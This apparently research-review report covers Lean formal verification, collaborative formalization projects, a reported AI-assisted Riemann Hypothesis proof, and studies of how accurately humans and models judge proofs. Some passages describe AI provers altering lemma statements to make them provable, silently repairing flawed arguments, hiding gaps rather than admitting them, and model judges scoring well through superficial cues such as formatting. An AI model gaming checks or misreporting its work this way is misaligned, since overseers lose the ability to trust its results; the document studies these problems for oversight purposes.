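The formal check also hasn't settled whether the Clay Mathematics Institute will award its million-dollar prize for the problem. On 22 November the institute's website still listed the hypothesis as unsolved. According to unwire.hk, the prize rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. In December the institute had not decided whether to give Alpöge the prize, and its president, Martin Bridson, said the rules dated from "a pre-AI era".

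Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has released a draft explanation of the methods, but by December no journal had published a complete readable account. Such an account will need its own review, because the audit doesn't cover the prose.

### What the researcher still has to trust

If a proof passes the audit, the most likely remaining problem is a mistake in the formal statement. That risk was small for the Riemann Hypothesis, because the statement is short and many experts had examined it. In the forum discussion, Timothy Chow considers an ordinary lemma in a preprint much harder to deal with than a famous conjecture like this. Even if the lemma's author is honest and helpful, an average referee can't easily tell whether the Lean theorem is the same as the one in the text. Most theorems in an experiment on judges will be like that lemma.

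The researcher also has to trust Mathlib's definitions, the three axioms and the tools. Comparator, the export tool or the operating system could contain a mistake. Running the audit on a second computer would catch a hardware fault, and using a second comparison tool, as Lean's users did in November, would help catch mistakes in the first. According to Xataka, Sutherland told Scientific American that the chance of something being wrong with the Riemann proof was roughly zero.

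Kernel errors are probably a very small share of the errors in an ordinary experiment. Silent repairs and mistranslated theorems can make several percent of the labels wrong, so a researcher with limited time should spend it on those. Adding nanoda to the audit is still worthwhile, since it takes one line in the configuration file. A verified kernel is hardly necessary for Putnam problems, but it would be fast enough to use if it can check 17 million lines in a few minutes.

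### How much work an experiment needs

The technical part of the audit takes little work. One benchmark on Reservoir requires users to install three tools at fixed versions: the sandbox, the export tool and Comparator. A single command, `lake test`, then checks a solution. LeanEval, the public leaderboard, runs Comparator automatically on every submission. Another package on Reservoir, for grading students' work, rebuilds each submission in a sandbox, exports it and runs it through the kernel again.

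A researcher who doesn't want to install anything can send both files to a hosted version. Axiom Math's *comparator* describes such a service, and its example sets limits of 120 seconds and 4 GB of memory. Even if 200 proofs each used the full two minutes, the run would take less than seven hours. But the service supports only Lean 4.21.0, and valid proofs written for other versions may fail there, so the researcher should choose one version before the provers start.

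Writing and reviewing the challenge files takes much longer than running the tools. Matched pairs reduce this work because a sound and a flawed proof of the same theorem can share a file. The audit should also cover disproofs. If the researcher calls a proof "flawed" because Lean accepted a counterexample to one of its steps, the label depends on the formal proof of that counterexample, which needs its own challenge file.

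Comparator can also protect the individual steps from being changed. Its `theorem_names` entry is a list, so a researcher who has written each step of the prose proof as a separate lemma can include those lemmas along with the final theorem. If the prover then changes 24 to 12 in one of them to make it provable, Comparator will reject the solution. But the prover could still prove every lemma and then prove the theorem without using any of them, so someone has to read the last part of the code to check whether the lemmas lead to the conclusion.

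## Projects in which people rely on the checker

The people who audited the Riemann Hypothesis proof hadn't followed its argument. They relied on Lean, much as mathematicians and volunteers have done since about 2020 when working together to formalize large proofs. A contributor to one of these projects may understand only a small part of the proof, and accepts the rest because Lean has checked it.

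### How a blueprint divides the work

Most of these projects use a blueprint, a plan that splits a large proof into small formal statements and shows which depend on which. Many use software written by the mathematician Patrick Massot, which displays the proof in ordinary prose, links each statement to its Lean version, and draws a graph whose colours show which parts are finished and which are ready to work on.

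Here is a tiny blueprint for the earlier theorem that 12 divides any number that both 4 and 6 divide:

```lean
-- first contributor
theorem three_dvd (n : Nat) (h : 6 ∣ n) : 3 ∣ n := by sorry

-- second contributor
theorem three_dvd_factor (a : Nat) (h : 3 ∣ 4 * a) : 3 ∣ a := by sorry

-- third contributor
theorem twelve_dvd (n : Nat) (h4 : 4 ∣ n) (h6 : 6 ∣ n) : 12 ∣ n := by
  obtain ⟨a, ha⟩ := h4
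  have h3 : 3 ∣ n := three_dvd n h6
  have h3a : 3 ∣ a := three_dvd_factor a (by omega)
  omega
```

The second contributor can prove `three_dvd_factor` without knowing that the project is about the number 12. `sorry` lets the third write the last theorem before either lemma has a proof. That person has to understand what the two lemmas state, but not why they are true. Once the other two have replaced their `sorry`s, the proof is complete.

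Someone has to understand the whole argument well enough to write the blueprint. In the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification*, Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, compares this mathematician to a program manager who designs the project while people around the world "fill the holes". The other contributors need to know Lean and enough mathematics to prove their own lemmas.

A mistake in an intermediate statement can't make the final theorem false. Suppose the second lemma in the blueprint had 2 in place of 3, so that it claimed 2 divides a whenever 2 divides 4a. This fails for a = 1, so whoever took on the lemma would get stuck and report the problem. If a lemma were true but too weak, the person who needed it for the next step would get stuck instead. So the organizers only have to be sure of the final statement and the definitions it uses. An experimenter who wants step labels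 has more to check, because every lemma must also match a sentence of the prose.

### Six projects

The main projects differ greatly in size and in how much was left for people to check:

| Project | What it formalized | When | What people still had to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liquid Tensor Experiment | A recent theorem that one of its authors was unsure of | December 2020 to July 2022 | Many definitions that Mathlib did not have |
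| Polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa | A new proof of about 30 pages | Three weeks in late 2023 | A short statement about finite sets |
| Equational Theories | About 22 million questions in algebra | September 2024 to April 2025 | The list of 4,694 laws |
| Carleson | A 1966 theorem on Fourier series and a new generalization | Mid-2024 to mid-2025 | The definitions in the generalization |
| Prime number theorem | A classical theorem on how rare primes become | 2024 to June 2025 | A short statement about counting primes |
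| Sphere packing | The densest packing of equal balls in eight dimensions | 2024 to February 2026 | The definition of density |

The Liquid Tensor Experiment began with a request from Peter Scholze, a Fields Medalist. He and Dustin Clausen had proved a theorem that their new approach to analysis depended on. In a guest post on Kevin Buzzard's blog, Scholze wrote that he had spent much of 2019 on the proof. He thought nobody else had gone through the details, and he still had some doubts.

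Within six months, a team led by Johan Commelin had formalized the part that worried him. *Nature* wrote about the result, according to the Simons Foundation, and the host of Quanta Magazine's *The Joy of Why* (2022) called it a big public relations win for Lean. Formalizing the rest of the theorem took another year.

Scholze could rely on the result only if the Lean definitions matched his own. The theorem involves objects that few mathematicians had worked with, so the team added examples to show that the definitions behaved as they should. Scholze said afterwards that the project had helped him see what made his proof work. The people formalizing it had to ask about every step, and some of their questions led to a simpler argument.

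The polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa project started from a proof that Timothy Gowers, Ben Green, Freddie Manners and Terence Tao had just completed and already trusted. It settled a well-known conjecture about strings of zeros and ones, which are added place by place without carrying. For any set A of such strings, if the set of all sums of two members of A is at most K times as large as A, then at most 2K¹² shifted copies of a single subgroup no larger than A are enough to cover A. The proof is dozens of pages long, but anyone who knows the subject can compare the theorem's statement with its Lean version in a few minutes.

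Tao then organized the Equational Theories Project, which had far too many results for anyone to read all the proofs. The project studied magmas. A magma is a set with an operation ◇ that combines any two members into one, and the operation need not follow any other rules. The project listed 4,694 possible laws, such as x ◇ y = y ◇ x, and set out to determine whether the first law implies the second for every ordered pair of different laws. That makes 4,694 × 4,693 = 22,028,942 questions.

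Some of the answers are easy. Rock, paper, scissors is a magma if x ◇ y is the winner between x and y. The order of the two players doesn't matter, so x ◇ y = y ◇ x. But (rock ◇ paper) ◇ scissors is scissors, while rock ◇ (paper ◇ scissors) is rock, so x ◇ y = y ◇ x does not imply (x ◇ y) ◇ z = x ◇ (y ◇ z). Many other answers follow from ones already known. If one law implies a second and the second implies a third, the first implies the third.

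Volunteers, some of them not professional mathematicians, sent in proofs and counterexamples, many found with automatic provers. Lean checked every contribution, so the organizers didn't need to know how reliable a volunteer or a program was. But they had to be sure that the laws were written correctly. One mistyped law would have affected up to 9,386 answers, because each law comes first in 4,693 questions and second in another 4,693.

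Lennart Carleson's theorem states, roughly, that a continuous function equals its Fourier series, a sum of simple waves, at almost every point. His original proof is notoriously difficult. Analysts in Bonn wrote an unusually detailed proof of a more general theorem, and Floris van Doorn led the work of formalizing it in Lean. The general theorem was new, so few people outside the group had read the argument that contributors were formalizing.

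Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University designed a blueprint for the prime number theorem, and volunteers worked through it slowly, some of them software engineers with a few free hours at the weekend. In June 2025 the Simons Foundation hosted a two-week workshop for 57 graduate students and early-career researchers, and in the second week a group worked on the remaining goals for eight hours a day. After five days Kontorovich could add the last step. The Simons Foundation points out that people can reuse the group's lemmas in later projects without having to read the proofs.

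The sphere-packing project formalized Maryna Viazovska's 2016 proof that equal balls in eight dimensions can fill at most π⁴/384 of the space, or about 25%. She and several colleagues wrote a blueprint and formalized parts of the proof. In February 2026 Gauss, an AI system made by the company Math, Inc., completed the formalization. The mathematicians still had to make sure that the Lean definition of density, which has to make sense for infinitely many balls, matched the one in Viazovska's theorem.

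### Buzzard and the Grothendieck counterexample

In July 2026 Buzzard relied on Lean for an argument he had refused to read. The argument concerned a question Alexander Grothendieck had asked some 60 years earlier. In an ordinary group with n members, combining any member with itself n times gives the identity, the member that changes nothing. Grothendieck asked whether the same holds for finite group schemes, which are roughly families of groups defined by polynomial equations. Buzzard had once spent a week on the problem without solving it.

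On 11 July an acquaintance told Buzzard that OpenAI's model Sol had found a counterexample, and sent him a 12-page PDF. Buzzard, who had missed an error in another AI-written text that week, replied that he was not reading AI-generated informal mathematics and asked for the whole argument in Lean. Four hours later he had a 1,076-line Lean file written by Anthropic's model Fable.

He first looked through the file for commands that could harm his computer. Then he compiled it and, according to his Xena Project post, needed less than five minutes in total to establish that:

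- the statement of the theorem used only concepts from Mathlib, so that a term like `HopfAlgebra` meant what mathematicians mean by it;
- the statement really was that a counterexample exists;
- the proof compiled.

He writes, "At this point I knew that we had a counterexample". It was a group scheme of order 4 for which combining a member with itself four times does not always give the identity. He suggested adding it to Mathlib, and his acquaintance submitted it.

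This was quicker than the audit of the Riemann proof, which also included a list of the axioms and checks with other kernels. Buzzard apparently considered those steps unnecessary for a short file from someone he knew.

The five minutes also depended on what Buzzard already knew. He helps to maintain Mathlib and knows the subject, so he could recognize the right statement. A person without that background might have needed days or overlooked a missing condition. Buzzard didn't learn whether the 12 pages were sound, since Fable could have repaired a mistake while translating them. In an experiment with judges, he would have returned no verdict on the prose.

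### What mathematicians miss in a proof they can't follow

Few mathematicians doubt Lean's verdict on a well-audited proof. Their disagreement is about whether it is enough.

Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, describe what a reader normally gets from a proof besides certainty. Experienced mathematicians form an impression of an argument, which Klowden and Tao call its "smell", before they check its steps. An argument smells good partly because it shows which steps are difficult, which are routine, and why the strategy succeeds. This helps readers use the idea elsewhere. It also makes them more confident that the proof can survive a small mistake, because a reader who understands the strategy can often repair a calculation ruined by a wrong sign.

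They worry that AI systems trained only to produce correct formal proofs will write "odorless" ones, which pass every check but give little insight. AlphaProof's solutions to the 2024 Olympiad problems, for example, contained redundant and inexplicable steps. Many such proofs could fill the literature with true and new results that teach nobody anything.

Smell may also mislead people who judge AI-written prose. Klowden and Tao note that it can look flawless but contain a blunder no trained mathematician would make, such as the claim that all odd numbers are prime. A mathematician who has learned to associate a polished style with competence may therefore accept too many AI-written proofs. This would be worth testing by giving judges the same argument in rough and polished versions.

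Klowden and Tao do not oppose formal verification, and they expect mathematicians to adapt to it as they did to computer proofs of the four colour theorem and the Kepler conjecture. The first states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ, and the second concerns the densest way to stack equal balls. Both proofs were controversial at first, but mathematicians came to accept such work after agreeing on new standards, such as publishing the code and separating the calculations from the rest of the argument. Klowden and Tao also say that formalizing a proof usually takes five to ten times as long as writing it, but that autoformalization is quickly reducing the extra time.

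The Riemann Hypothesis proof made the disagreement public. While others were still checking the code, Fields medallist James Maynard of the University of Oxford said he was "98 or 99 percent certain" that the proof was correct, according to a news report quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that he later said he was "super excited" but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof had come from AI, and noted that no human yet fully understood it.

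Martin Bridson of the Clay Mathematics Institute called the announcement historic but expected that understanding the proof would take time. The institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) describes the path from the announcement to "the required state of rigorous human understanding" as arduous. It says that the principles behind the prize rules concern both correctness and "the broad acceptance that flows from understanding". A Lean proof therefore meets only part of the institute's standard for the prize.

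Other mathematicians objected to how Levent Alpöge released the proof. Andrew Granville of the University of Montreal called the four-page note messy and said Alpöge should have explained the proof better before publishing it, according to Omni's *AI-chefen*, which cites *Nature*. Brian Conrad of Stanford University called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that one doesn't fully understand. (Conrad had supervised the doctorate of Alessandro Masullo, who released an incomplete proof of his own the same day.) In *The Observer*, Eugenia Cheng compared the proof to flying to the top of Everest by helicopter, which she said would have nothing to do with mountaineering. The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* quotes her as doubting that the proof is mathematics at all.

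### Certainty first, understanding later

De Moura takes the opposite view. In interviews recorded before Alpöge's announcement, several mathematicians said how they would feel about a Lean-checked proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that nobody could understand. Head Topics' *AIによるリーマン予想証明の可能性と人間的理解のジレンマ* summarizes their answers. De Moura said such a proof would be a great achievement, even if nobody understood it at first, provided that people had checked the formal statement and several kernels had accepted the proof. Researchers could then divide it into parts and study them one at a time.

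For some purposes, only the truth of a theorem matters. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, points out that mathematicians have proved hundreds of results that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true, then". Those results now hold without the condition, and nobody has to understand Alpöge's proof to use them. The hypothesis plays the same role in these results as a lemma does in a blueprint.

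Jordan Ellenberg of the University of Wisconsin–Madison disagreed in the same interviews, saying that he personally would not count a 20-billion-token Lean proof that nobody could read as a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. Kontorovich said that he does mathematics to understand, so he would ask the AI system how it had solved the problem. Both can accept that the theorem is true, but they also want something from a proof that Lean was not designed to provide.

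A more useful question is how likely mathematicians are to understand the proof later. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto distinguished between a badly explained proof and one so complicated that nobody could get through it in a lifetime. Many mathematicians would work on understanding the first kind, with help from AI. The second kind would make them surer of a conjecture they already believed, but would otherwise change little in their work.

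The evidence so far is mixed on whether checking a proof by computer helps people understand it. The Liquid Tensor Experiment helped Scholze understand his proof better, but he had written it himself and knew what it was meant to do. The four colour theorem has had a computer-checked proof for decades, but Tao said in his interview that there is still no conceptually clear one.

It isn't yet clear which case the Riemann proof will resemble. Alpöge wrote in his announcement, quoted in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, that he expected others to simplify the argument massively, probably very soon. Jonathan Keating of the University of Oxford said that OpenAI's earlier proof of a weaker result, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, had turned out to use many familiar ideas. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* reports that Keating thought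 at first glance that Alpöge's proof was completely different.

Masullo wrote his draft of more than 900 pages over almost 12 years, without AI. Conrad considered it credible and without major gaps, but Masullo said that it was not fit for submission. At the end of November, mathematicians were still working through it, although Masullo could answer their questions. By then they were almost certain of another proof that nobody could fully explain.

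AI systems may also do much of the explaining. Adam Brown of Google DeepMind hopes that they will become better than people at both finding and interpreting proofs, and will patiently explain complicated arguments to readers. But somebody still has to judge whether the explanation is right. Alpöge warned in a footnote to his announcement that his own account of Claude's parts of the argument "might make zero sense". He had relied on an AI-generated summary for it, and referred anyone with doubts to the Lean code, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*.

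### Why the projects say little about judges

These projects are evidence that people can make good use of work by contributors they have no particular reason to trust, including AI systems. The subject must be one that Lean can express, and experts must write the final statement and the definitions correctly, but nobody has to be able to tell a sound proof from a flawed one by reading it.

Because contributors relied on Lean to check proofs, these projects can't show how well people judge them. If a volunteer on the Equational Theories Project submitted a bad proof, Lean rejected it, so nobody had to decide whether it was convincing. The organizers didn't ask contributors which proofs they would have believed without Lean, and nobody planted flawed arguments to see who would notice them. The best-known projects are also the ones that succeeded, and their volunteers had chosen to learn Lean,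 so they aren't a representative group of judges.

People did judge definitions and final statements, but nobody measured how accurately they did so either. A researcher could make a rough estimate from the projects' public records of code changes. If those records showed 40 wrong statements, of which reviewers had caught 30 before they entered the project and accepted 10, the reviewers' false acceptance rate for statements would be at least 25%. It could be higher because reviewers might also have accepted wrong statements that nobody has found yet.

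A future project could collect better evidence with little extra work. Each lemma in a blueprint usually comes with a short prose proof. Before contributors start on a lemma, the organizers could ask them to read this proof and give the probability that it is sound. If an AI system had written the proof, the answers would be the kind of judgements the experiment needs, from people who were going to study the lemma anyway. The contributors' later work in Lean would help to label the proofs as sound or flawed, although an expert would still have to look at the cases in which a contributor had repaired the argument or given up.

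## How well human and model judges have done

Few researchers have used Lean to score judges. Most have treated experts' verdicts as the right answers, so their results show how often a judge agrees with experts, and a judge who finds an error the experts missed is marked wrong. The main exception is LeanPRM-Bench, on which four commercial models labelled every step correctly in 72–80% of the proofs. Some of its Lean-based labels are probably wrong too.

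### Thirty referees and 39 AI-written solutions

In June 2026, mathematicians met at Harvard University to judge AI-written proofs for the second round of First Proof. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, describe the procedure. Mathematicians contributed ten research problems that they had solved but not published. Four AI systems had 24 hours to work on them without human help, and produced 39 solutions. (One system failed to answer one problem because of a technical fault.)

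The organizers recruited 30 specialists as referees and hid the systems' identities behind animal names such as Ocelot and Badger. Two or three referees read each solution and gave it one of four ratings. The editors then turned their reports into a single decision:

| Editors' decision | Solutions |
|---|---|
| Essentially flawless | 5 |
| Minor revisions | 12 |
| Major revisions | 3 |
| Reject | 19 |

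A solution passed if it needed at most minor revisions. Referees who were unsure how serious an error was had to ask themselves whether they would trust a mathematician in the field to fix it without further review. An experimenter can't simply use these decisions as labels, because a solution that needs minor revisions may contain a real but easily repaired error, or may only lack citations.

The referees mostly agreed. The paper gives no overall rate of agreement, but the editors' summaries mention no solution that one referee passed and another failed. The disagreements they describe are between neighbouring ratings. For example, one referee called a solution in computability theory essentially flawless, while the other wanted minor revisions.

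Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, later used the referees' reports to test an AI verifier. They left out one system whose proofs each had many errors. From the rest, they kept only the solutions that every referee had failed or every referee had called flawless, leaving 13 flawed solutions and 3 correct ones. They don't name the excluded system, but it was probably Princeton's, which had nine of its ten solutions rejected. If so, the 13 are all the failed solutions from the other three systems, and the referees were unanimous on each.

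The referees' agreement doesn't show that they were right. They worked in the same place and could ask each other mathematical questions, but only for clarification. Three specialists can also overlook the same gap, and nobody had planted errors to see who would find them.

As in the first round, checking the proofs was hard even for specialists. Nikhil Srivastava, one of the organizers, told Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences that referees had noticed many citations for routine steps but less detail on the hardest parts. One solution about matroids, which generalize the idea of independent vectors, relied on a statement wrongly attributed to the literature. After spending a long time on this statement, the referees decided that it was probably true but would take substantial work to prove.

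First Proof changed the scoring for its third round, released on 14 October 2026. According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), an incorrect solution could now score below zero, while a blank or an admitted partial result scored zero for correctness. This gives a system a reason to admit a gap instead of hiding it. It also means success rates from the two rounds aren't comparable.

### How accurate are the experts?

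First Proof can't show how accurate human judges are, because it treated the referees' verdicts as correct. Some evidence comes from easier problems. Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, introduced ProofBench, a set of 435 AI-written solutions to 145 competition problems. Five people with experience of the Putnam or national Olympiads marked the solutions out of 7. For the 41% of solutions marked by more than one person, the marks were within a point of each other 87.5% of the time.

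However, moving the pass mark by one point can change whether a proof counts as correct. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) uses ProofBench and counts only proofs marked 7 as correct. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues, 2025) also uses ProofBench but counts proofs marked 6 as correct too, so a judge who accepts a proof marked 6 is wrong in the first study and right in the second.

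Mahdavi and colleagues also looked at the Open Proof Corpus, in which people marked thousands of AI-written proofs as correct or incorrect. They cite an estimate that the human markers were right 90.4% of the time, so even a perfect judge would match the marks on only about 90% of proofs. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, scored 87.7% using the majority of eight verdicts on each proof. Mahdavi and colleagues concluded that the test set is too noisy for strong judges, because it leaves almost no room to measure improvement.

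Kevin Buzzard overlooked a false claim in an AI-written algebra text, a rare case in which a formal counterexample corrected an expert reader. It fits Klowden and Tao's warning that such prose can look flawless and still contain a blunder. But this is a single anecdote, which Buzzard reported only because a machine happened to find the error, so it doesn't show how often experts miss such errors.

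### Leniency towards university-level proofs

There is more evidence about model judges. *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) uses 272 problems at advanced undergraduate and early graduate level, in ten subjects from analysis to graph theory. Five AI models each wrote a proof for every problem. To establish the ground truth, 48 people with doctoral training spent more than 1,000 hours marking the proofs from 0 to 1. Two people marked each problem where possible, and a third settled disagreements. A proof needed a mark of at least 0.9 to pass, which allowed small faults in the writing but no gap in the logic.

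Seven models, including one of the five that had written the proofs, then marked them. The results for three of them were:

| Judge | Sound proofs accepted | Flawed proofs accepted | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 91% | 38% | 77% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 88% | 40% | 74% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 98% | 75% | 61% |

(Gonzalez and colleagues report the false acceptance rates. The other figures follow from these and from the share of all proofs that each judge passed.)

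The overall pass rate is a poor measure of a judge because opposite errors can cancel out. DeepSeek-V3 passed 72.2% of the proofs, closer than any other model to the experts' 67.7%, but this is partly because it rejected 12% of the sound proofs, which offset many of the flawed ones it accepted.

The models were most lenient in combinatorics, where a proof often has to construct an object with particular properties. Llama 4 Maverick's marks there were 0.36 too high on average. In complex analysis, some models were harsher than the experts, apparently because they penalized unexplained routine steps that the experts accepted. A judge's false acceptance rate in one subject is therefore a poor predictor of its rate in another.

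Gonzalez and colleagues tested several possible explanations for the models' leniency. Models hardly favoured proofs by other models from the same developer. Asking for a pass or fail instead of a mark made little difference. Stricter instructions didn't help much either. GPT-5.2 Pro's marks correlated with the experts' at 0.69 under the usual instructions and 0.67 under rules that penalized unexplained use of advanced theorems. Qwen 2.5 Max and Llama 4 Maverick gave slightly higher marks to proofs with more mathematical typesetting, but GPT-5.2 Pro did not.

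The 38% figure is for the best judge in an early 2026 study. Developers have since released newer models, so the figure may be too high for current judges.

### Judging with and without a marking scheme

ProofBench shows how much a judge's performance can depend on what else it has to read. Ma and colleagues gave each model the proof with no further material, with a correct reference solution, with a marking scheme, or with both. The marking scheme listed the steps that earned points and the mistakes that lost them. An AI model wrote it from the reference solutions, and the human markers used it too. The table shows how many points too high the models' marks were on average, out of 7:

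| Judge | Nothing else | Reference solution | Marking scheme | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.92 | 0.48 | −0.38 | −0.01 |
| GPT-5 | 1.03 | 0.80 | −0.18 | 0.30 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.58 | 2.45 | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4o | 2.61 | 1.89 | 1.00 | 1.82 |

All four models graded too generously without help. Giving DeepSeek-R1 a correct solution helped surprisingly little, perhaps because a model without the marking scheme still has to work out which differences between two proofs matter.

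Ma and colleagues' best system, ProofGrader, gives a strong model both documents and combines several of the model's marks. The system's marks differed from the experts' by 0.93 points on average. When it chose the best of 16 attempts at each problem, the chosen proofs averaged 4.14 points. Proofs chosen by a judge that only gave verdicts of correct or incorrect averaged 2.48, and the attempts that experts had marked highest averaged 4.62.

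This is useful for training a model on problems with known solutions. But someone deciding whether to believe a new theorem has neither a reference solution nor a marking scheme, so the "nothing else" column is more relevant to oversight. Its numbers are out of date, because the models in the table are from 2024 and 2025 and newer ones have done considerably better on similar proofs.

### Can smaller models judge proofs?

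Naik and colleagues tested some of those newer models in April 2026. They used Olympiad-level problems with AI-written proofs from three datasets, including ProofBench, and took human marks as the ground truth. The six judges were two leading commercial models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and four smaller open models. Each judge read every proof three times under each of three sets of instructions.

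Average balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B, one of the open models, to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Most of the gap came from flawed proofs, which the smaller models accepted more often than the larger ones did, by an average of 13.3 percentage points. The two groups' rates of rejecting sound proofs differed by only 1.1 points. The smaller models were also more likely to change their verdict when they read the same proof again.

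The wording of the instructions mattered for every model. When told to check each step strictly, most models accepted almost no flawed proofs, but they also rejected many sound ones. GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy fell the most, by 27.3%. Naik and colleagues suggest that a judge who goes through a proof line by line may miss a later passage that resolves an apparent gap.

The researchers then read the judges' explanations for their wrong verdicts and found two common patterns. In one, the judge repeated the flawed reasoning and declared it valid. In the other, it invented the missing argument and accepted the proof as if the author had supplied it. This is the same silent repair that makes formalizers unreliable as labellers, so models seem to make this mistake both when writing Lean and when only reading prose.

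One of their new prompts uses this habit. It asks the judge to repair the proof and then reject it if the repair was more than trivial. An AI agent developed this prompt and 11 others to make GPT-OSS-120B find the errors in 140 flawed proofs. For all but three or five of the proofs (the paper gives both numbers), at least one prompt led the model to the right error. GPT-5 Mini had identified the errors beforehand using correct solutions, and people checked only 15 of its descriptions.

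Some of the 12 prompts also rejected up to 37% of the sound proofs, so a model isn't a good judge just because it finds an error with one of them. Naik and colleagues therefore developed a second set of prompts, which produces 12 verdicts on each proof, and accepted a proof if at least 8 were favourable. On ProofBench, this raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2%, about the level of the commercial models. An experimenter who reports that a model is a weak judge should therefore say how many times it read each proof and what its instructions were.

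### Good scores for the wrong reasons

A judge can also score well without following the mathematics. Mahdavi and colleagues noticed that AI models often got geometry wrong in the Open Proof Corpus. They also noticed that OpenAI's models, which were right more often than others, often separated sections with three hyphens. They wrote a rule that accepted a proof only if it contained three hyphens and the problem did not contain the word "triangle". The rule judged about 65% of the proofs correctly, more than GPT-4.1 did. A small classifier with no understanding of proofs scored 75%, beating Claude Sonnet 4 by over 5 points.

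Stronger judges now score higher than both tricks, with GPT-OSS-120B reaching 87.7%. But a strong judge could still be using the same clues for part of its score. To test this, Mahdavi and colleagues took 19 hard competition problems with numerical answers and collected equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong answers to each. They used the known answers as the ground truth, so a judge could not infer the verdict from the type of problem or the style of the solver.

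The researchers used this test on a smaller open model, Qwen3-30B, before and after training it on human marks from the Open Proof Corpus. On a separate set of proofs with more reliable human marks, the share of accepted proofs that were sound rose from 23% to 54%. On the balanced test, the share of accepted solutions with the right answer rose only from 60% to 63%. The model had simply become stricter, accepting 17% of the solutions with the right answer, down from 67%. The researchers suspect it had learned to recognize the style of a bad proof, such as missing justifications, and had not become much better at checking the mathematics.

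This test counts a bad argument with the right answer as correct, as did the labels that Kirchner and colleagues used. Matched pairs of proofs by the same system, with labels checked in Lean, would avoid this problem.

### Checking a proof in pieces

Barkallah and colleagues tried to give model judges one of Lean's advantages without using Lean. A theorem in Lean lists everything it assumes, so the kernel can check its proof without rereading the rest of the file. In ordinary prose, an assumption may be ten pages away from the step that relies on it. Their method, called pseudo-formalization, rewrites a proof as modules in ordinary language. Each module states its premises, its conclusion and the argument that connects them, and names any other modules it uses.

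They illustrate the method with a flawed solution to a problem from the 2024 IMO. The solution first shows that a certain set S can't contain both a number and its negative. A later lemma treats this as if all the nonzero numbers in S had the same sign. In simplified form, the module for that step would be:

```
Premise:     S never contains both d and −d, for any nonzero d.
Conclusion:  All nonzero members of S have the same sign.
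Argument:    This follows from the premise.
```

The mistake is easy to see when the two claims are next to each other. The set containing 1 and −2 satisfies the premise but not the conclusion. To notice the mistake in the original solution, a reader had to remember exactly what the earlier passage had proved.

A language model does the rewriting, and can compare the result with the original and correct any differences. The model then checks each module separately, assuming that the modules it depends on are right, and decides which objections are serious enough to report. The process can run several times, in which case the proof passes only if no run finds an error. Unlike Lean, this process can't guarantee that a proof is correct, because a model does all the checking. The rewriting could also accidentally repair a mistake in the original.

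The researchers tested the method on three sets of proofs, comparing it with asking the same model to judge the original text. The first set, Hard2Verify, has 200 AI-written competition proofs with a label for every step. With eight runs, GPT-5.4 mini found about 90% of the wrong steps either way, but it wrongly flagged 28% fewer correct steps when it used modules.

The hardest test was FirstProofGradingBench, which consists of the 16 First Proof solutions on which the referees agreed. Their reports described 24 separate errors in the 13 flawed solutions, and the verifier, GPT-5.5, had to give the right reason for its objection as well as the right place. The results of a single run were:

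| Method | Share of the 24 errors found | Share of objections that matched an error |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the original proof | 54% | 76% |
| Checking modules | 66% | 77% |

The improvement amounts to about three more errors caught, so it could easily be due to chance. Further runs raised the second method's share to 71% and hardly helped the first. The test included only three correct solutions, too few to estimate reliably how often either method would reject a sound proof.

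The result is encouraging for automatic refereeing, but it doesn't test oversight. GPT-5.5 was again not a weak judge, since three of the four systems in that round of First Proof relied mainly on the closely related GPT-5.5 Pro. GPT-5.5 also combined the referees' reports into the list of 24 errors and decided which of its own objections matched them.

### Errors that people and models both miss

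Barkallah and colleagues' third test used errors that human authors had missed. They collected 100 mathematics preprints whose authors had posted a correction and said which lemma or theorem was wrong. The authors' notes identified 109 errors, which served as the ground truth. GPT-5.4 mini missed roughly 40% of them with either method, even after eight runs. It also raised several objections per paper that matched no note, some of which may be real errors that the authors never mentioned.

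In one of these papers, the proof of a lemma used only one of the two equations that define a set. The author withdrew the argument and no longer knew whether the paper's main result was true. Every line of such a proof can look reasonable because the mistake is an omission.

Similar omissions occur in AI-written proofs. In QEDBench, one model assumed that a graph was finite when the problem also allowed infinite ones, and another overlooked the requirement that a graph be connected. Other proofs confused a stronger kind of convergence with a weaker one. A reader who knows the subject may supply the missing condition without noticing, as the models did in the study by Naik and colleagues.

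Citations can hide the same kind of jump. In First Proof, a solution about random processes cited a theorem as if it held everywhere, but the theorem holds only "almost everywhere", which allows a negligible set of exceptions. Those exceptions were the problem's main difficulty. All three referees rejected the solution, but the editors noted that a non-expert would have trouble isolating the error. A student judge would probably miss it, and a mathematician from another field might too.

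No study has given people and models the same flawed proofs and used labels from Lean to identify which errors each group misses. The evidence for people is especially limited, because most of these studies have no record of the errors that the experts missed.

### Where human marks would need Lean

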